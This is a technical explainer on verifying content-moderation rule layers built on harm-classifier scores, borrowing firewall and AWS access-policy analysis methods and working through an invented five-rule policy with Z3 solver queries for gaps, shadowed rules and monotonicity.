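# Verifying content policies built from uncertain harm classifiers

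## How classifier scores become block or allow decisions

Content moderation software helps platforms and operators of AI systems decide which posts, images and messages to allow. It commonly has two parts. A *harm classifier* is a machine-learning model that scores content for one kind of harm, such as violence or self-harm, usually between 0 and 1. A *rule layer* applies explicit rules to these scores to decide whether to block the content, allow it or send it to a person. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post on Facebook or Instagram is hate speech or graphic violence, and a separate system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers.

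The rule layer implements a written policy, which *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) defines as any set of natural-language rules by which a platform decides whether to prohibit content for safety reasons. Translating those rules into conditions on numbers can go wrong. Two rules may contradict each other, or an exception may let through more than intended. Verifying a content policy means searching for such faults systematically and, where possible, proving that there are none. Engineers first built the methods for firewalls and access control systems, whose rules rest on *crisp conditions*, which are plainly true or false of a request, such as whether it uses a certain port or comes from a user with a certain role. By contrast, a classifier can only estimate whether a picture is violent, and it is sometimes wrong.

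### What classifiers return

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free service that classifies text and images, lists 13 categories of harm. For each item, the service returns an overall flag and, for each category, a true-or-false value and a score that expresses the model's confidence that the item belongs in that category. The list of all an item's scores is its *score vector*. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and about 0.001 for self-harm, and the service flags it only for violence.

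A score of 0 in this output can mean either that the classifier found no sign of harm or that it did not check for it. Seven of the categories, including hate and harassment, work only on text, so the service returns 0 for all seven when a developer submits an image without text. A hateful image then gets the same hate score as a harmless one. A separate field shows which kinds of input each score applies to, so a developer can distinguish the two cases, but a rule that uses only the score will treat them the same.

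Hive, which sells classifiers to platforms, groups its image model's classes into "heads". The gun head in Hive's *Visual Moderation* has four classes: a gun in someone's hand, a gun not in hand, an animated gun, and no gun. Scores within a head sum to 1. In Hive's sample output, the gun in hand scores 0.88 and the other three classes score 0.04 each. Thresholds need to account for similar classes splitting the score. Hive's blood head, for example, separates very bloody images from slightly bloody ones. If an image scored 0.55 on the first class and 0.42 on the second, the combined score for visible bleeding would be 0.97, but neither class would reach a threshold of 0.90.

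Separate heads score an image independently. Hive warns in the sexual content section of *Visual Moderation* that a high score on a negative class does not make an image clean, since a picture that scores 0.99 for no sexual activity can still score high for nudity. A platform that switched suppliers but kept its rules would also have a different policy, because services use the same category names for different content. OpenAI's self-harm category covers content that promotes or encourages self-harm, including eating disorders, while Hive's covers cutting, burning, suicide and other methods visible in an image.

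### What a score means

A high violence score usually means that the model is confident the content is violent, not that the violence is severe. Google's *Safety settings*, written for developers who use its Gemini models, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up." The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, but a reader might consider the second more severe. The filters described there block based on probability, so a setting could block the first sentence and allow the second.

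Some services report severity as well as probability. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* includes a sample response with a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity score of 0.43. By default, the filters block content when either score reaches the level the developer has chosen. Hive's *Customize Thresholds for Model Classifications* explains that its image models return a confidence score between 0 and 1, while its text models return a severity level from 0 to 3. A platform that moderates both images and text has to compare each result with a threshold on the matching scale.

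Nine in ten items that score 0.9 will be harmful only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies, and a platform can't assume that. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that closes at the end of 2026. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, they argue that its score doesn't correspond to the prevalence of harm, its severity, or the level of agreement among human annotators. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, a mixture unlike any real comment section. Perspective also scores each text in isolation, so the same words get the same score regardless of who writes them and to whom.

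Scores can also change over time. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a changelog. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Any rule with a fixed threshold would have decided those prompts differently, though nobody had edited it. OpenAI plans to continuously upgrade its own model and warns that policies built on the model's scores may need recalibration.

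### From scores to rules

A *threshold* is the score at which a rule condition becomes true. The condition "violence is at least 0.90" is false at 0.89 and true at 0.90, even if the two pictures look alike. Hive suggests that customers start at 0.90 for any class, then analyse thresholds on a natural sample of their own data. The choice matters even for ordinary content. OpenAI's service flags the war-film frame at 0.86, but a rule with a threshold of 0.90 would not act on it.

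People who write rules can combine conditions. In Hive's moderation dashboard, all the class thresholds in a row must hold (AND), and a post falls into a category if it matches at least one row (OR). It is easy to make mistakes when writing these conditions. To illustrate a range of scores for human review, Hive gives an inequality that requires a score to be at most 0.7 and at least 0.9. No number satisfies both, so a rule with this condition would never apply. The explanation beside it, "score between 0.7 and 0.9", gives the intended range. A reader can find this mistake, and many larger ones in rule layers, without looking at any images.

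A rule pairs a condition with an action. One example in Hive's *Defining Moderation Rules* deletes any post whose image the classifier marks as sexually explicit; another acts only when the text is classified as bullying and the image as hateful. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bluesky's rule engine likewise applies fixed thresholds to Hive scores.

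When several rules match the same post, the software needs a way to decide what to do. Under a *first-match policy*, the first matching rule in an ordered list decides. Moderation API, a commercial service, runs its *Content rules* from top to bottom until one returns allow, review or reject. Hive lets customers run either the first matching rule only or all of them in order. Coop, an open-source moderation tool from ROOST, runs the action of every automated enforcement rule that matches, so one post can trigger several actions and no rule overrides another.

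In a first-match policy, exceptions also depend on the order of the rules. Hive offers a recipe for a platform that accepts swimwear but wants to flag other suggestive pictures. The platform first allows images that score above 0.9 for both "suggestive" and "female swimwear", and then flags any others that score above 0.9 for "suggestive". If the two rules were swapped, the exception would never take effect. Even in the right order, the first rule could allow pictures that the platform wants to flag. For example, a photograph of two women, one in a bikini and one in lingerie, could score above 0.9 for both classes.

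If no rule applies, the decision falls to the *default*. Moderation API ends its lists with a fallback based on a severity score. A policy may also send an item to a person instead of blocking or allowing it. By default, Hive marks certain image classes for review when they score between 0.7 and 0.9. In a pilot on a Google review queue that covered more than 20 policies, Thomas and colleagues found that a language model could decide 41.5% of the queue automatically, which left human raters more time for borderline content. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces more automated enforcement, with people still making the most complex, high-impact decisions. Human review lets people correct some classifier errors, but it also adds thresholds, since somebody has to decide where the uncertain range begins and ends.

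### An example policy

A small invented policy can show most of the faults that verification methods check for. It uses three classifier scores: *v* for violence, *h* for self-harm, and *n* for news or educational context, which is not a harm but can be scored in the same way. The policy applies only the first rule that matches.

| Rule | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | *n* at least 0.80 | allow |
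| R2 | *v* at least 0.90 | block |
| R3 | *v* at least 0.60 and *h* at least 0.60 | block |
| R4 | *v* at least 0.95 and *n* at least 0.85 | block |
| R5 | *h* below 0.60 | allow |

The policy has no default outcome and no review outcome. R1 is the exception for news and education. R2 blocks content that is very probably violent, and R3 sets a lower threshold for blocking when signs of violence and self-harm occur together. R4 was added to block the clearest cases of violence even when they come with news context. R5 allows what remains if it shows little sign of self-harm.

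Real policies contain both kinds of provision. YouTube makes exceptions for content with educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context. It also lists material it may remove whatever the context, including the act of decapitation and footage filmed by the perpetrator of a deadly attack. Its staff and systems first check for a violation and then consider context case by case, whereas under R1 one number determines the outcome before any other rule applies.

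Score vectors list *v*, *h* and *n* in that order. For (0.75, 0.80, 0.20), R3 holds, R1 and R2 do not, and the policy blocks the content.

A *conflict* exists when two rules with different decisions apply to the same score vector. For example, the vector (0.92, 0.10, 0.85) might come from a news report with a violent photograph. R1 allows the report and R2 blocks it. R1 comes first, so the report stays up, presumably as intended. Any policy with exceptions will have such conflicts. They still deserve inspection, because the outcome depends entirely on the order of the rules, and someone who later reorders them may not realise that.

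The vector (0.20, 0.95, 0.10) could belong to a post that encourages suicide without showing any violence. R3 requires a violence score of at least 0.60, R5 requires a low self-harm score, and the remaining rules do not apply either. The vector therefore lies in a *gap*, a set of score vectors to which no rule applies. What happens to the post then depends on the surrounding software, and if that software publishes by default, the post appears.

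R4 is a *shadowed rule*, meaning it never determines the outcome because earlier rules cover every case it covers. The vector (0.97, 0.10, 0.90) meets R4's condition, but R1 has already allowed the content. The same happens for every vector that meets R4's condition, since any *n* of at least 0.85 is also at least 0.80.

*Unintended permissiveness* means that the policy allows content its writers meant to block. At (0.99, 0.85, 0.90), the conditions of R1, R2, R3 and R4 all hold, and the policy allows the content even though three of those rules would block it. Calling this a fault requires knowing what the writers intended, and the existence of R4 is strong evidence of that. Working products have similar problems. Moderation API warns customers that its default order places a rule allowing trusted authors above the rule rejecting banned ones, so a banned author would still be allowed if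 a moderator had manually promoted them to "trusted".

### Whether the rules are right and whether the scores are right

All of these faults concern the scores as numbers, regardless of how accurate the classifiers are. R4 would be a shadowed rule whether the classifiers were perfect or returned random scores. Logic can therefore often settle whether the rules express what their writers meant about scores, without examining any content. Checking whether the scores are right about the content requires evidence about the classifiers.

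Repairing every fault in the list would not correct the classifier's scores. A video of a beheading might still receive the vector (0.40, 0.05, 0.10), and R5 would allow it. The rules would have worked as intended, but on a wrong score. A documentary about a massacre might receive (0.93, 0.10, 0.30), and R2 would block it because the classifier had missed the educational context. Editing the rules could reduce the effect of such errors, for instance by sending more content to human review.

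The example policy is especially vulnerable to errors in the context score *n*. R1 is applied first and depends only on *n*, so an inflated context score overrides any score for violence or self-harm. Uploaders have some control over *n* if the classifier responds to captions or commentary they add. YouTube guards against similar manipulation by stating that added context does not guarantee an exception. For the riskiest material, including graphic violence and self-harm, it requires the context to be in the video or audio itself.

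## Proofs about firewall and access control rules

A firewall accepts or denies each packet of data that crosses the edge of a network. Its rules test fields in the packet's header, such as the source address and the destination port, a number that identifies a service (port 25 is for email between servers). Each condition is either true or false, and a header can take only finitely many values, so a program can prove what a list of rules does with every possible packet. Testing can't establish this because there are far too many packets to try.

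Administrators need help checking their firewall rules. *FIREMAN*, by Yuan, Mai and colleagues, cites a 2004 study by Wool of 37 firewalls in working company networks. All 37 had errors, and all but one had several.

### Anomalies between pairs of rules

The firewalls in this literature are mostly first-match policies. The following invented list has four rules and denies by default:

| Rule | Source | Destination port | Decision |
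|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | mail server | 25 | accept |
| F2 | office network | any | accept |
| F3 | anywhere | 25 | deny |
| F4 | office network | 3127 | deny |

The mail server belongs to the office network. The network's administrators want no other machine to send email directly. They added F4 because a computer worm uses port 3127 as a back door.

*Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) classifies the problems that can arise between two such rules. An earlier rule *shadows* a later one if it matches every packet the later one matches but makes a different decision. F2 shadows F4, so the back door stays open. A rule is *redundant* if removing it would not change the firewall's decisions. F1 is redundant because F2 would accept the mail server's email anyway.

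In a *correlation*, two rules with different decisions match some of the same packets, but each also matches packets that the other does not. F2 and F3 both match email from the office, and their order alone determines what happens to it. A *generalization* is a later rule that matches every packet an earlier rule matches, plus others, and has a different decision. F3 generalizes F1 because it denies email from everywhere, while F1 makes an exception for the mail server.

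Al-Shaer and colleagues use "shadowing" only when the two decisions differ. R1 and R4 would still be in this relation if R2 in the example content policy allowed content instead of blocking it. A rule that repeats an earlier decision counts as redundant instead. Their fifth anomaly, *irrelevance*, is a rule about traffic that never passes through the firewall.

This scheme treats shadowing and redundancy as errors. Correlation and generalization only trigger warnings, because administrators often use them deliberately to write exceptions. Moving F2 to the end of the example list, for instance, lets F4 take effect and makes F1 no longer redundant, because F3 would deny the mail server's email without it. The list then does what its administrators wanted, but it still contains one correlation (F3 and F2) and two generalizations (F3 of F1, and F2 of F4). The number of conflicts in a policy is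 therefore a poor measure of how faulty it is.

### Following every packet down the list

Comparing rules two at a time misses some faults. Suppose one rule denies traffic from the lower half of an address block and another denies traffic from the upper half. A later rule that accepts traffic from the whole block never takes effect, although neither earlier rule alone covers it. Yuan and colleagues built FIREMAN to find such cases by comparing each rule with the combined effect of all the rules before it.

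The program tracks the set *A* of packets accepted so far and the set *D* of packets denied so far. The undecided packets are *R* = all packets − (*A* ∪ *D*). When the program reaches a rule that matches the set *P*, it adds the undecided packets in that set, *R* ∩ *P*, to *A* if the rule accepts and to *D* if the rule denies. Before each update, it checks how *P* relates to the three sets. If *P* is contained in *R*, the rule doesn't overlap with any earlier rule. If *P* and *R* share no packets, the rule will never decide any packet.

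On the original order of the four-rule list, the procedure runs as follows:

| Rule | Undecided packets that the rule matches | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | email from the mail server | none |
| F2 | everything else from the office | F1 is redundant |
| F3 | email from outside the office | warning: F1 and F2 have already accepted the office's email |
| F4 | none | error: F2 has already accepted all its packets |

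The other rules don't cover packets from outside the office to ports other than 25, so the default denies them. Without a default, the policy would have a gap, because nothing would determine whether to allow or deny these packets.

The sets are far too large to list, so FIREMAN stores each one as a *binary decision diagram*, a graph that branches on the bits of the packet header. Two descriptions of the same set always produce the same diagram, which makes sets easy to compare. The program visits each rule once. In tests on artificial rules, checking time grew in proportion to the number of rules, and a list of 800 took less than three seconds. In the earlier pairwise method, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of rules.

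FIREMAN also compares the accepted packets with a blacklist of traffic that should never get in and, if the administrator supplies one, a whitelist of traffic that always should. Yuan and colleagues ran it on three real configurations with 249, 94 and 36 rules and found violations of common security guidelines in all three. In the 94-rule firewall, the administrator wrote a comment about wanting to deny all unroutable packets. The rules named three blocks of private addresses, but later general rules let in packets from other, unassigned blocks. None of the three firewalls properly restricted access to the firewall itself.

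The warnings were less informative. The largest configuration produced 16, eight correlations and eight generalizations, all from nine rules that accepted certain diagnostic messages to individual machines and denied them to the rest of the network. Yuan and colleagues concluded that these rules were probably correct. They call the underlying problem an "intention gap". The program can prove that two rules overlap, but only the administrator knows whether the overlap is intentional.

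### Rules that cannot overlap

Another approach is to design the policy in a form that rules out conflicts and gaps from the start. Mohamed Gouda and Alex Liu proposed *firewall decision diagrams* for this purpose in 2004. Each node tests one header field, each branch leaving it is labeled with a set of values for that field, and each path ends in a decision. At each node, the sets on the branches may not overlap, and together they must include every possible value.

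A diagram for the office firewall could test the source first, with one branch for the mail server, one for the rest of the office and one for everywhere else. The mail server's branch then tests the port, denying 3127 and accepting all others. The branch for the rest of the office also tests the port, denying 25 and 3127 and accepting all others. The third branch denies everything. Each of the five paths through the diagram becomes a rule. Every packet matches exactly one rule, so the rules have no gaps or conflicts and their order doesn't matter.

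The administrator still has to put the right decision at the end of each path. Explicit paths can make a policy longer, since an exception that takes one line in an ordered list may need several branches. Gouda and Liu therefore designed the policy as a diagram and generated a compact ordered list from it. According to Yuan and colleagues, Gouda and Liu also proposed designing several versions of the same firewall and using the diagrams to check whether the versions are equivalent. If two versions disagree on a decision, at least one designer got it wrong.

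### Access policies as formulas

Access control policies specify who may do what to which resource, such as whether a student may read a file. Their conditions can involve names with wildcards, group membership and dates, which are harder to handle as sets of header bits. Researchers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead translate policies into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe their tool Zelkova with the files of a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. A request has three variables here: *p* for the person or group making it, *a* for the action and *r* for the resource.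 The first statement of X becomes:

*a* = "read" and *p* = "students" and *r* = "exam"

The order of statements in an AWS policy does not affect its result. The policy allows a request if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. The formula for a whole policy therefore joins its allow statements with "or" and adds "and not" for each deny statement. X becomes "X₀ or X₁", and Y becomes "Y₀ and not Y₁".

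To check whether Y permits everything that X permits, the solver looks for values of *p*, *a* and *r* that make "X and not Y" true. There are none, so Y permits every request that X permits. The reverse search, for "Y and not X", finds requests that only Y permits. Under Y, for instance, students can read the class roster. Strangers can read the whole folder, including the answers, because the deny statement names only students. A person checking Y line by line could easily miss this, since each statement looks reasonable by itself.

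### Four queries

The same translation supports four kinds of query. In the table, P and Q stand for the formulas of two policies.

| Query | What the solver searches for | What it proves if there is no solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | a forbidden request that P allows | P allows no forbidden request |
| Comparison of permissiveness | a request that P allows and Q does not | Q allows everything that P allows |
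| Equivalence | a request that only one of P and Q allows | P and Q allow the same requests |
| Change impact | a request that only the old or only the new version allows | the edit changed no decision |

To check reachability, someone has to describe the forbidden requests, which Zelkova's users can do by writing another policy. Suppose the university wants people to read course files only from its own network. An administrator writes a policy that allows reading from inside the network and every other action from anywhere. This policy refuses only attempts to read from outside. The real policy breaks the university's rule if it allows any request that this one refuses.

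Comparing two policies' permissiveness in both directions shows whether the first is more permissive, less permissive, equivalent, or incomparable because each allows something the other does not. This is useful when someone reorganises a policy without meaning to change what it allows. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example in Cedar, a newer open-source policy language in which "permit" rules grant access and any matching "forbid" rule overrides them. A photo-sharing application lets people view a picture if they own it, or if it is a non-private PNG or JPEG file. A developer splits this rule into three: permit owners, permit PNG and JPEG files, and forbid private files.

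The three rules seem to match the original, but the analysis tool classified the new version as less permissive. The forbid rule overrides the permission for owners, so they can no longer see their own private photos. Attaching the privacy condition to the second permit rule fixes this, and the tool proved the corrected version equivalent to the original. A few tests with public photos would have passed both before and after the fix.

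Besides giving a verdict, change impact analysis identifies requests that an edit affects. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a to-do list application with one rule that lets all users create lists and see which lists they own, and another that forbids interns to create lists. A developer combines the two rules, but the new rule also stops interns from seeing which lists they own. The solver finds a request that only the old version allows, in which an intern named Aaron asks to see his own lists. From this example, the developer can see which condition to narrow. An earlier program, Margrave, offered change impact analysis for part of the access control language XACML.

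Cedar's command-line tool also checks a single policy for rules that have no effect. It reports permit rules that another permit rule makes unnecessary, permit rules that a forbid rule completely overrides, and conditions that can never be true, like the contradictory score range in Hive's documentation. The tool labels the first kind "shadowed", although Al-Shaer and colleagues would call it redundant.

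### Speed and scale

The wildcards in AWS policies make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete, so the worst-case solving time is believed to grow exponentially with the size of the policy. Real policies are usually much easier. Backes and colleagues timed a million randomly selected queries, and Zelkova answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. One of them is an extension that the team wrote because two standard solvers could not settle certain comparisons between patterns with several wildcards. If no solver finishes in time, Zelkova returns "unknown".

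In 2018, AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day, for instance to label storage folders as public or not public. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, gives a figure of a billion calls a day. Torlak also notes that Zelkova's translation is *sound* but not *complete*. This means the analysis never declares a policy safe when a violation exists, but it can report violations that could not occur.

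Amazon designed Cedar to allow both guarantees, which restricted what the language could include. Groups that belong to other groups were particularly difficult to handle. Without rules about group membership, a solver might report a violation in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A, which cannot happen in a real system. Ruling out such loops for all possible groups would make the problem undecidable, meaning that no program could answer every query. Cutler and colleagues observed that a policy can only refer to a limited number of people, groups and resources, and that ruling out loops among those is enough. In their tests on three applications, translating and solving a query took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Rego, a popular policy language with fewer restrictions, belongs to a family for which equivalence is undecidable.

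A solver's answer is only as reliable as the translation from policy to formula. A mistake in the translation could lead to a proof about a slightly different policy. SymCert has machine-checked proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, that its translation matches the meaning of Cedar policies. The proofs caught subtle bugs in how the translation simplified formulas and handled errors. Torlak recorded 158 hours for writing the programs and 505 hours for the proofs, but most of that work is reusable. Programming and verifying five analyses on top of it, including equivalence and a check for whether two policies ever allow the same request, took one working day.

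Torlak then applied a demonstration tool to eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. Half of the queries for each application took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. The tool found possible mistakes in three of the eight applications, and all of these mistakes were rules that other rules shadowed or made redundant. The developers wrote these policies as examples for others to follow, so such faults are probably at least as common in ordinary policies.

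### Counting allowed requests

A comparison can show that one policy is more permissive than another, but not by how much. In *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) measure permissiveness as the number of different requests a policy allows. Their tool translates the policy into a formula, as Zelkova does, and counts the solutions. To do this, it builds an automaton, a kind of flow chart that spells out every acceptable request character by character, and calculates the number of paths through it. On one small policy, the tool counted all 130,000 or so solutions within a second, while an ordinary solver that listed them one at a time had found 3,446 after 20 minutes.

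Eiers and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mistake that AWS made in December 2021. An update to the policy for its automated support systems added many actions, accidentally including permission to read the contents of stored files. A bot published the change, users raised concerns, and AWS withdrew the permission. In a simplified version of the policy, the update raised the number of allowed actions from 24 to 47 and the number of allowed requests from about 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ to 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵. Removing the permission to read files lowers the number of allowed requests to 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵, a drop of about a fifth. Removing a harmless-looking action that describes a job leaves it at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵. In both cases, a plain comparison would show only that the policy had become less permissive.

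These enormous numbers include every resource name of up to 100 characters, whether or not the resource exists. An organisation that knows its own resources can count only those. Dividing the count by the number of all possible requests gives the probability that the policy would allow a request picked uniformly at random. This probability is not the share of actual traffic that the policy allows, because real requests don't resemble random strings. The count also doesn't measure how much damage a request could do, so permission to delete a single important database adds very little to it.

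Counting takes longer than a yes-or-no query. For 41 policies that Eiers and colleagues collected from AWS user forums, the average time ranged from 0.27 seconds for policies on user accounts to about 10 seconds for policies on virtual machines. Counting is still fast enough to run after every edit, and a sudden jump in the count could prompt someone to check what changed.

### What the proofs assume

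Before a policy can be proved correct, someone has to specify the property to prove. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, found that many of Zelkova's users had trouble with this. They wanted to know whether their policy was correct, but had to work out what "correct" meant and express it as a query. The team's solution, which AWS offers as IAM Access Analyzer, produces a short list of who has access for the user to judge. One example policy allows requests from network A, network B or organisation 2, but denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. The tool reduces this to three findings: access is open to network A, to organisation 2, and to organisation 1 when it uses network B.

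The list is guaranteed to cover every request the policy allows, so if each finding is acceptable, the policy is too. It can also cover a few requests that the policy denies, such as those from organisation 2 through network B. Users still have to recognise an unwanted finding. If they write properties by hand instead, a policy may fail a check because the property is wrong, as Eiers and colleagues point out.

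The attributes that a rule tests must also be accurate. If a rule lets only a file's owner open it, the solver can prove that nobody else gets in, assuming the system has recorded the right owner and correctly identified the person making the request. In the data breach at the bank Capital One, an attacker gained access to a role (a set of permissions that a user or program can take on) whose policy was broad enough to allow listing and downloading stored files. A narrower policy would have limited the damage, but analyzing the policy could not have revealed that the wrong person was using the role. Missing attributes can also cause problems, because some AWS conditions hold automatically when the attribute they test is absent.

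Finally, the conditions must be exact. A firewall can read a port number directly from the packet's header. A condition on a classifier's score is also exact, so a solver can reason about it in the same way, but the proof covers only the score and not the content.

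## Proofs about rules over scores

The methods for firewalls and access control also work on the example policy if the analysis allows each of its three scores to take any value from 0 to 1, regardless of the other two. The possible score vectors then fill a cube with sides of length 1.

The policy has three thresholds for *v* (0.60, 0.90 and 0.95), one for *h* (0.60) and two for *n* (0.80 and 0.85). They divide the range of *v* into four intervals, that of *h* into two and that of *n* into three, which splits this cube into 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 boxes. Within a box, each rule's condition is either true everywhere or false everywhere, so the policy treats all the vectors in it alike. Checking one vector from each box therefore gives a complete proof for the infinitely many vectors in the cube.

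Listing every box soon becomes impractical, since ten scores with three thresholds each produce over a million boxes. An SMT solver can check the rules without listing them. In *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study rules that use classifier scores to route questions to different language models. They write that solver-based analysis is decidable when attributes have finitely many possible values. Continuous scores don't, but threshold rules over them are still decidable because comparisons between real numbers and constants belong to linear real arithmetic, where a solver can always determine whether a solution exists. The same is true of rules that compare sums of scores with fixed weights to a threshold.

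### The example policy, rule by rule

FIREMAN's procedure for tracking undecided packets works equally well for score vectors. The table shows which score vectors are still undecided before each rule is applied. Volume is the share of the cube, which differs from the share of posts because real scores are not spread evenly.

| Rule | Undecided vectors that the rule matches | Volume | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
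| R1 | *n* at least 0.80 | 0.200 | allow |
| R2 | *n* below 0.80, *v* at least 0.90 | 0.080 | block |
| R3 | *n* below 0.80, *v* from 0.60 to below 0.90, *h* at least 0.60 | 0.096 | block |
| R4 | none | 0 | none |
| R5 | *n* below 0.80, *v* below 0.90, *h* below 0.60 | 0.432 | allow |
| No rule | *n* below 0.80, *v* below 0.60, *h* at least 0.60 | 0.192 | default |

R4 never decides anything, so the policy allows all the content that only R4 was meant to stop. The gap, shown in the last row, takes up almost a fifth of the cube.

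Finding conflicts requires comparing each rule that allows content with each rule that blocks it. Five of the six pairs overlap. R1 and R2 both apply when *n* is at least 0.80 and *v* is at least 0.90, a volume of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. R1 and R3 overlap on 0.032, of which R2 also covers 0.008. In total, R1 allows a volume of 0.044 that R2 or R3 would otherwise block, which is 22% of everything R1 allows. The largest overlap, 0.06, is between R2 and R5. It is harmless because R2 comes first and correctly blocks violent content that shows no sign of self-harm.

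An editor can remove an overlap without changing any decision. Adding "and *n* below 0.80" to R2 would end its conflict with R1, but R1 would still allow the same violent news reports. The compiler that Liu and colleagues extended suggests this kind of edit. In one example, a physics question activates both the "math" and "science" conditions, and the math rule has priority. The compiler proposes changing the science rule to "science and not math". The rules no longer overlap, but the question still goes to the math model.

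### Two solver queries

R4 is shadowed if no vector meets its condition while failing those of R1, R2 and R3. In the input language of Z3, a widely used SMT solver, the search for such a vector looks like this:

```
(declare-const v Real)
(declare-const h Real)
(declare-const n Real)
(assert (and (<= 0.0 v 1.0) (<= 0.0 h 1.0) (<= 0.0 n 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= v 0.95) (>= n 0.85)))          ; R4 applies
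(assert (not (>= n 0.80)))                      ; R1 does not
(assert (not (>= v 0.90)))                      ; R2 does not
(assert (not (and (>= v 0.60) (>= h 0.60))))    ; R3 does not
(check-sat)
```

The answer is "unsat", short for unsatisfiable. The line for R4 requires *n* to be at least 0.85 and the line for R1 requires it to be below 0.80, so no vector can satisfy both.

The query for gaps keeps the first four lines and then requires all five rules to fail:

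```
(assert (not (>= n 0.80)))                      ; R1
(assert (not (>= v 0.90)))                      ; R2
(assert (not (and (>= v 0.60) (>= h 0.60))))    ; R3
(assert (not (and (>= v 0.95) (>= n 0.85))))    ; R4
(assert (not (< h 0.60)))                       ; R5
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

This time the answer is "sat", and the last command prints a solution. It could be (0.20, 0.95, 0.10), the post that encourages suicide without showing violence. One solution proves that there is a gap but doesn't show how large it is. Here the size is easy to work out. The line for R5 requires *h* to be at least 0.60, so the line for R3 can only hold if *v* is below 0.60. The first line requires *n* to be below 0.80, so the volume of the gap is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.192.

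### What the default does to a gap

If the surrounding software blocks by default, it blocks every post in the gap, and the policy allows only what R1 or R5 explicitly allows. A forgotten rule then can't let a harmful post through, but the policy can block too much. A post about recovering from self-harm might receive (0.05, 0.65, 0.20), and the software would block it although no rule blocks it. If the software allows by default, it allows even a post with the highest possible self-harm score and no violence. Switching the default from block to allow reduces the blocked volume from 0.368 to 0.176 under the same rules.

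Access control has the same problem. In the policy language XACML, one program evaluates the policy and returns "permit", "deny" or "not applicable", and a second program enforces the result. Ramli (2015), in *Detecting Incompleteness, Conflicting and Unreachability XACML Policies using Answer Set Programming*, distinguishes two kinds of enforcer. A deny-biased enforcer grants access only if the result is "permit", while a permit-biased enforcer grants access unless the result is "deny". If the enforcer is permit-biased, an intruder can get in by finding a request that no policy covers.

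Content filters often work like the permit-biased program, because most of what people post is acceptable. When a developer requests moderation scores along with a generated reply, OpenAI's model still generates the reply, and the developer's software has to check the scores before showing it. If the software has no rule for a certain score, the user sees the text. On Bluesky, a post stays unlabelled unless a rule adds a label. Singh and colleagues examined 36 unsafe image posts that Bluesky had missed. In 14 of them, none of the scores that Bluesky's rules use came near a threshold, but classes that no rule used scored at least 0.80.

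The policy's writers could close the gap in the example by adding a final rule, R6, that blocks content with *h* at least 0.60. R5 and R6 together cover every vector that reaches them. An equivalence query would show that R6 changes no decisions where the software already blocks by default, but R6 would keep the policy working if the platform later moved it to software with a different default. Liu and colleagues propose a stricter approach, a tree-shaped notation in which leaving out the final "else" is an error, so a policy with a gap would not compile.

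### Moving R4 to the top

Placing R4 before R1 means R4 can take effect. A solver can check what this edit changes by searching for a vector that the old and new versions treat differently. It could return (0.97, 0.10, 0.90), which R1 allowed and R4 now blocks. All the differences lie where *v* is at least 0.95 and *n* is at least 0.85, a volume of 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075. A search for vectors that only the new version allows finds none, so the edit makes the policy strictly less permissive.

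Of the 0.044 that R1 let past R2 and R3, 0.0365 remains. Much of that is presumably intended, since R1 exists to protect news reports. But the new version also has a gap that is hard to see by reading the rules. With *v* at 0.97 and *h* at 0.10, it blocks content when *n* is 0.70, allows it at 0.82, and blocks it again at 0.90. R1's condition on *n* is met from 0.80 and R4's only from 0.85, so extremely violent content is allowed between those values. The simplest fix is to delete the condition on *n* from R4, which would then block all content with *v* at least 0.95.

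### Can a higher harm score help?

If a policy blocks a post, it should not allow an otherwise identical post with a higher violence score. A policy with this property is *monotone* in *v*. The query for it needs two score vectors that differ only in their violence scores, *v* and *v′*:

*v′* > *v* and the policy blocks (*v*, *h*, *n*) and the policy allows (*v′*, *h*, *n*)

If there is no solution, a higher violence score can never turn a block into an allow. The example policy passes this test for both *v* and *h*, whichever default the software uses. R2 and R3 set only minimums for harm scores, so they still apply when a score rises. R1 depends only on *n*. R5 is the only other rule that allows content, and a higher *h* can only stop it from applying. Content in the gap already has an *h* of at least 0.60, so raising either harm score leaves it in the gap or brings it under R2 or R3. Moving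 R4 to the top doesn't change this result.

A small mistake is enough to fail the test. Suppose R2 applied only to violence scores from 0.90 to 0.98, perhaps because a rule that has since been deleted used to handle the highest scores. The policy would block content scored (0.97, 0.10, 0.10) but allow content scored (0.99, 0.10, 0.10), because R5 would apply instead of R2. Someone who tested the policy with a few typical violent pictures could easily miss this.

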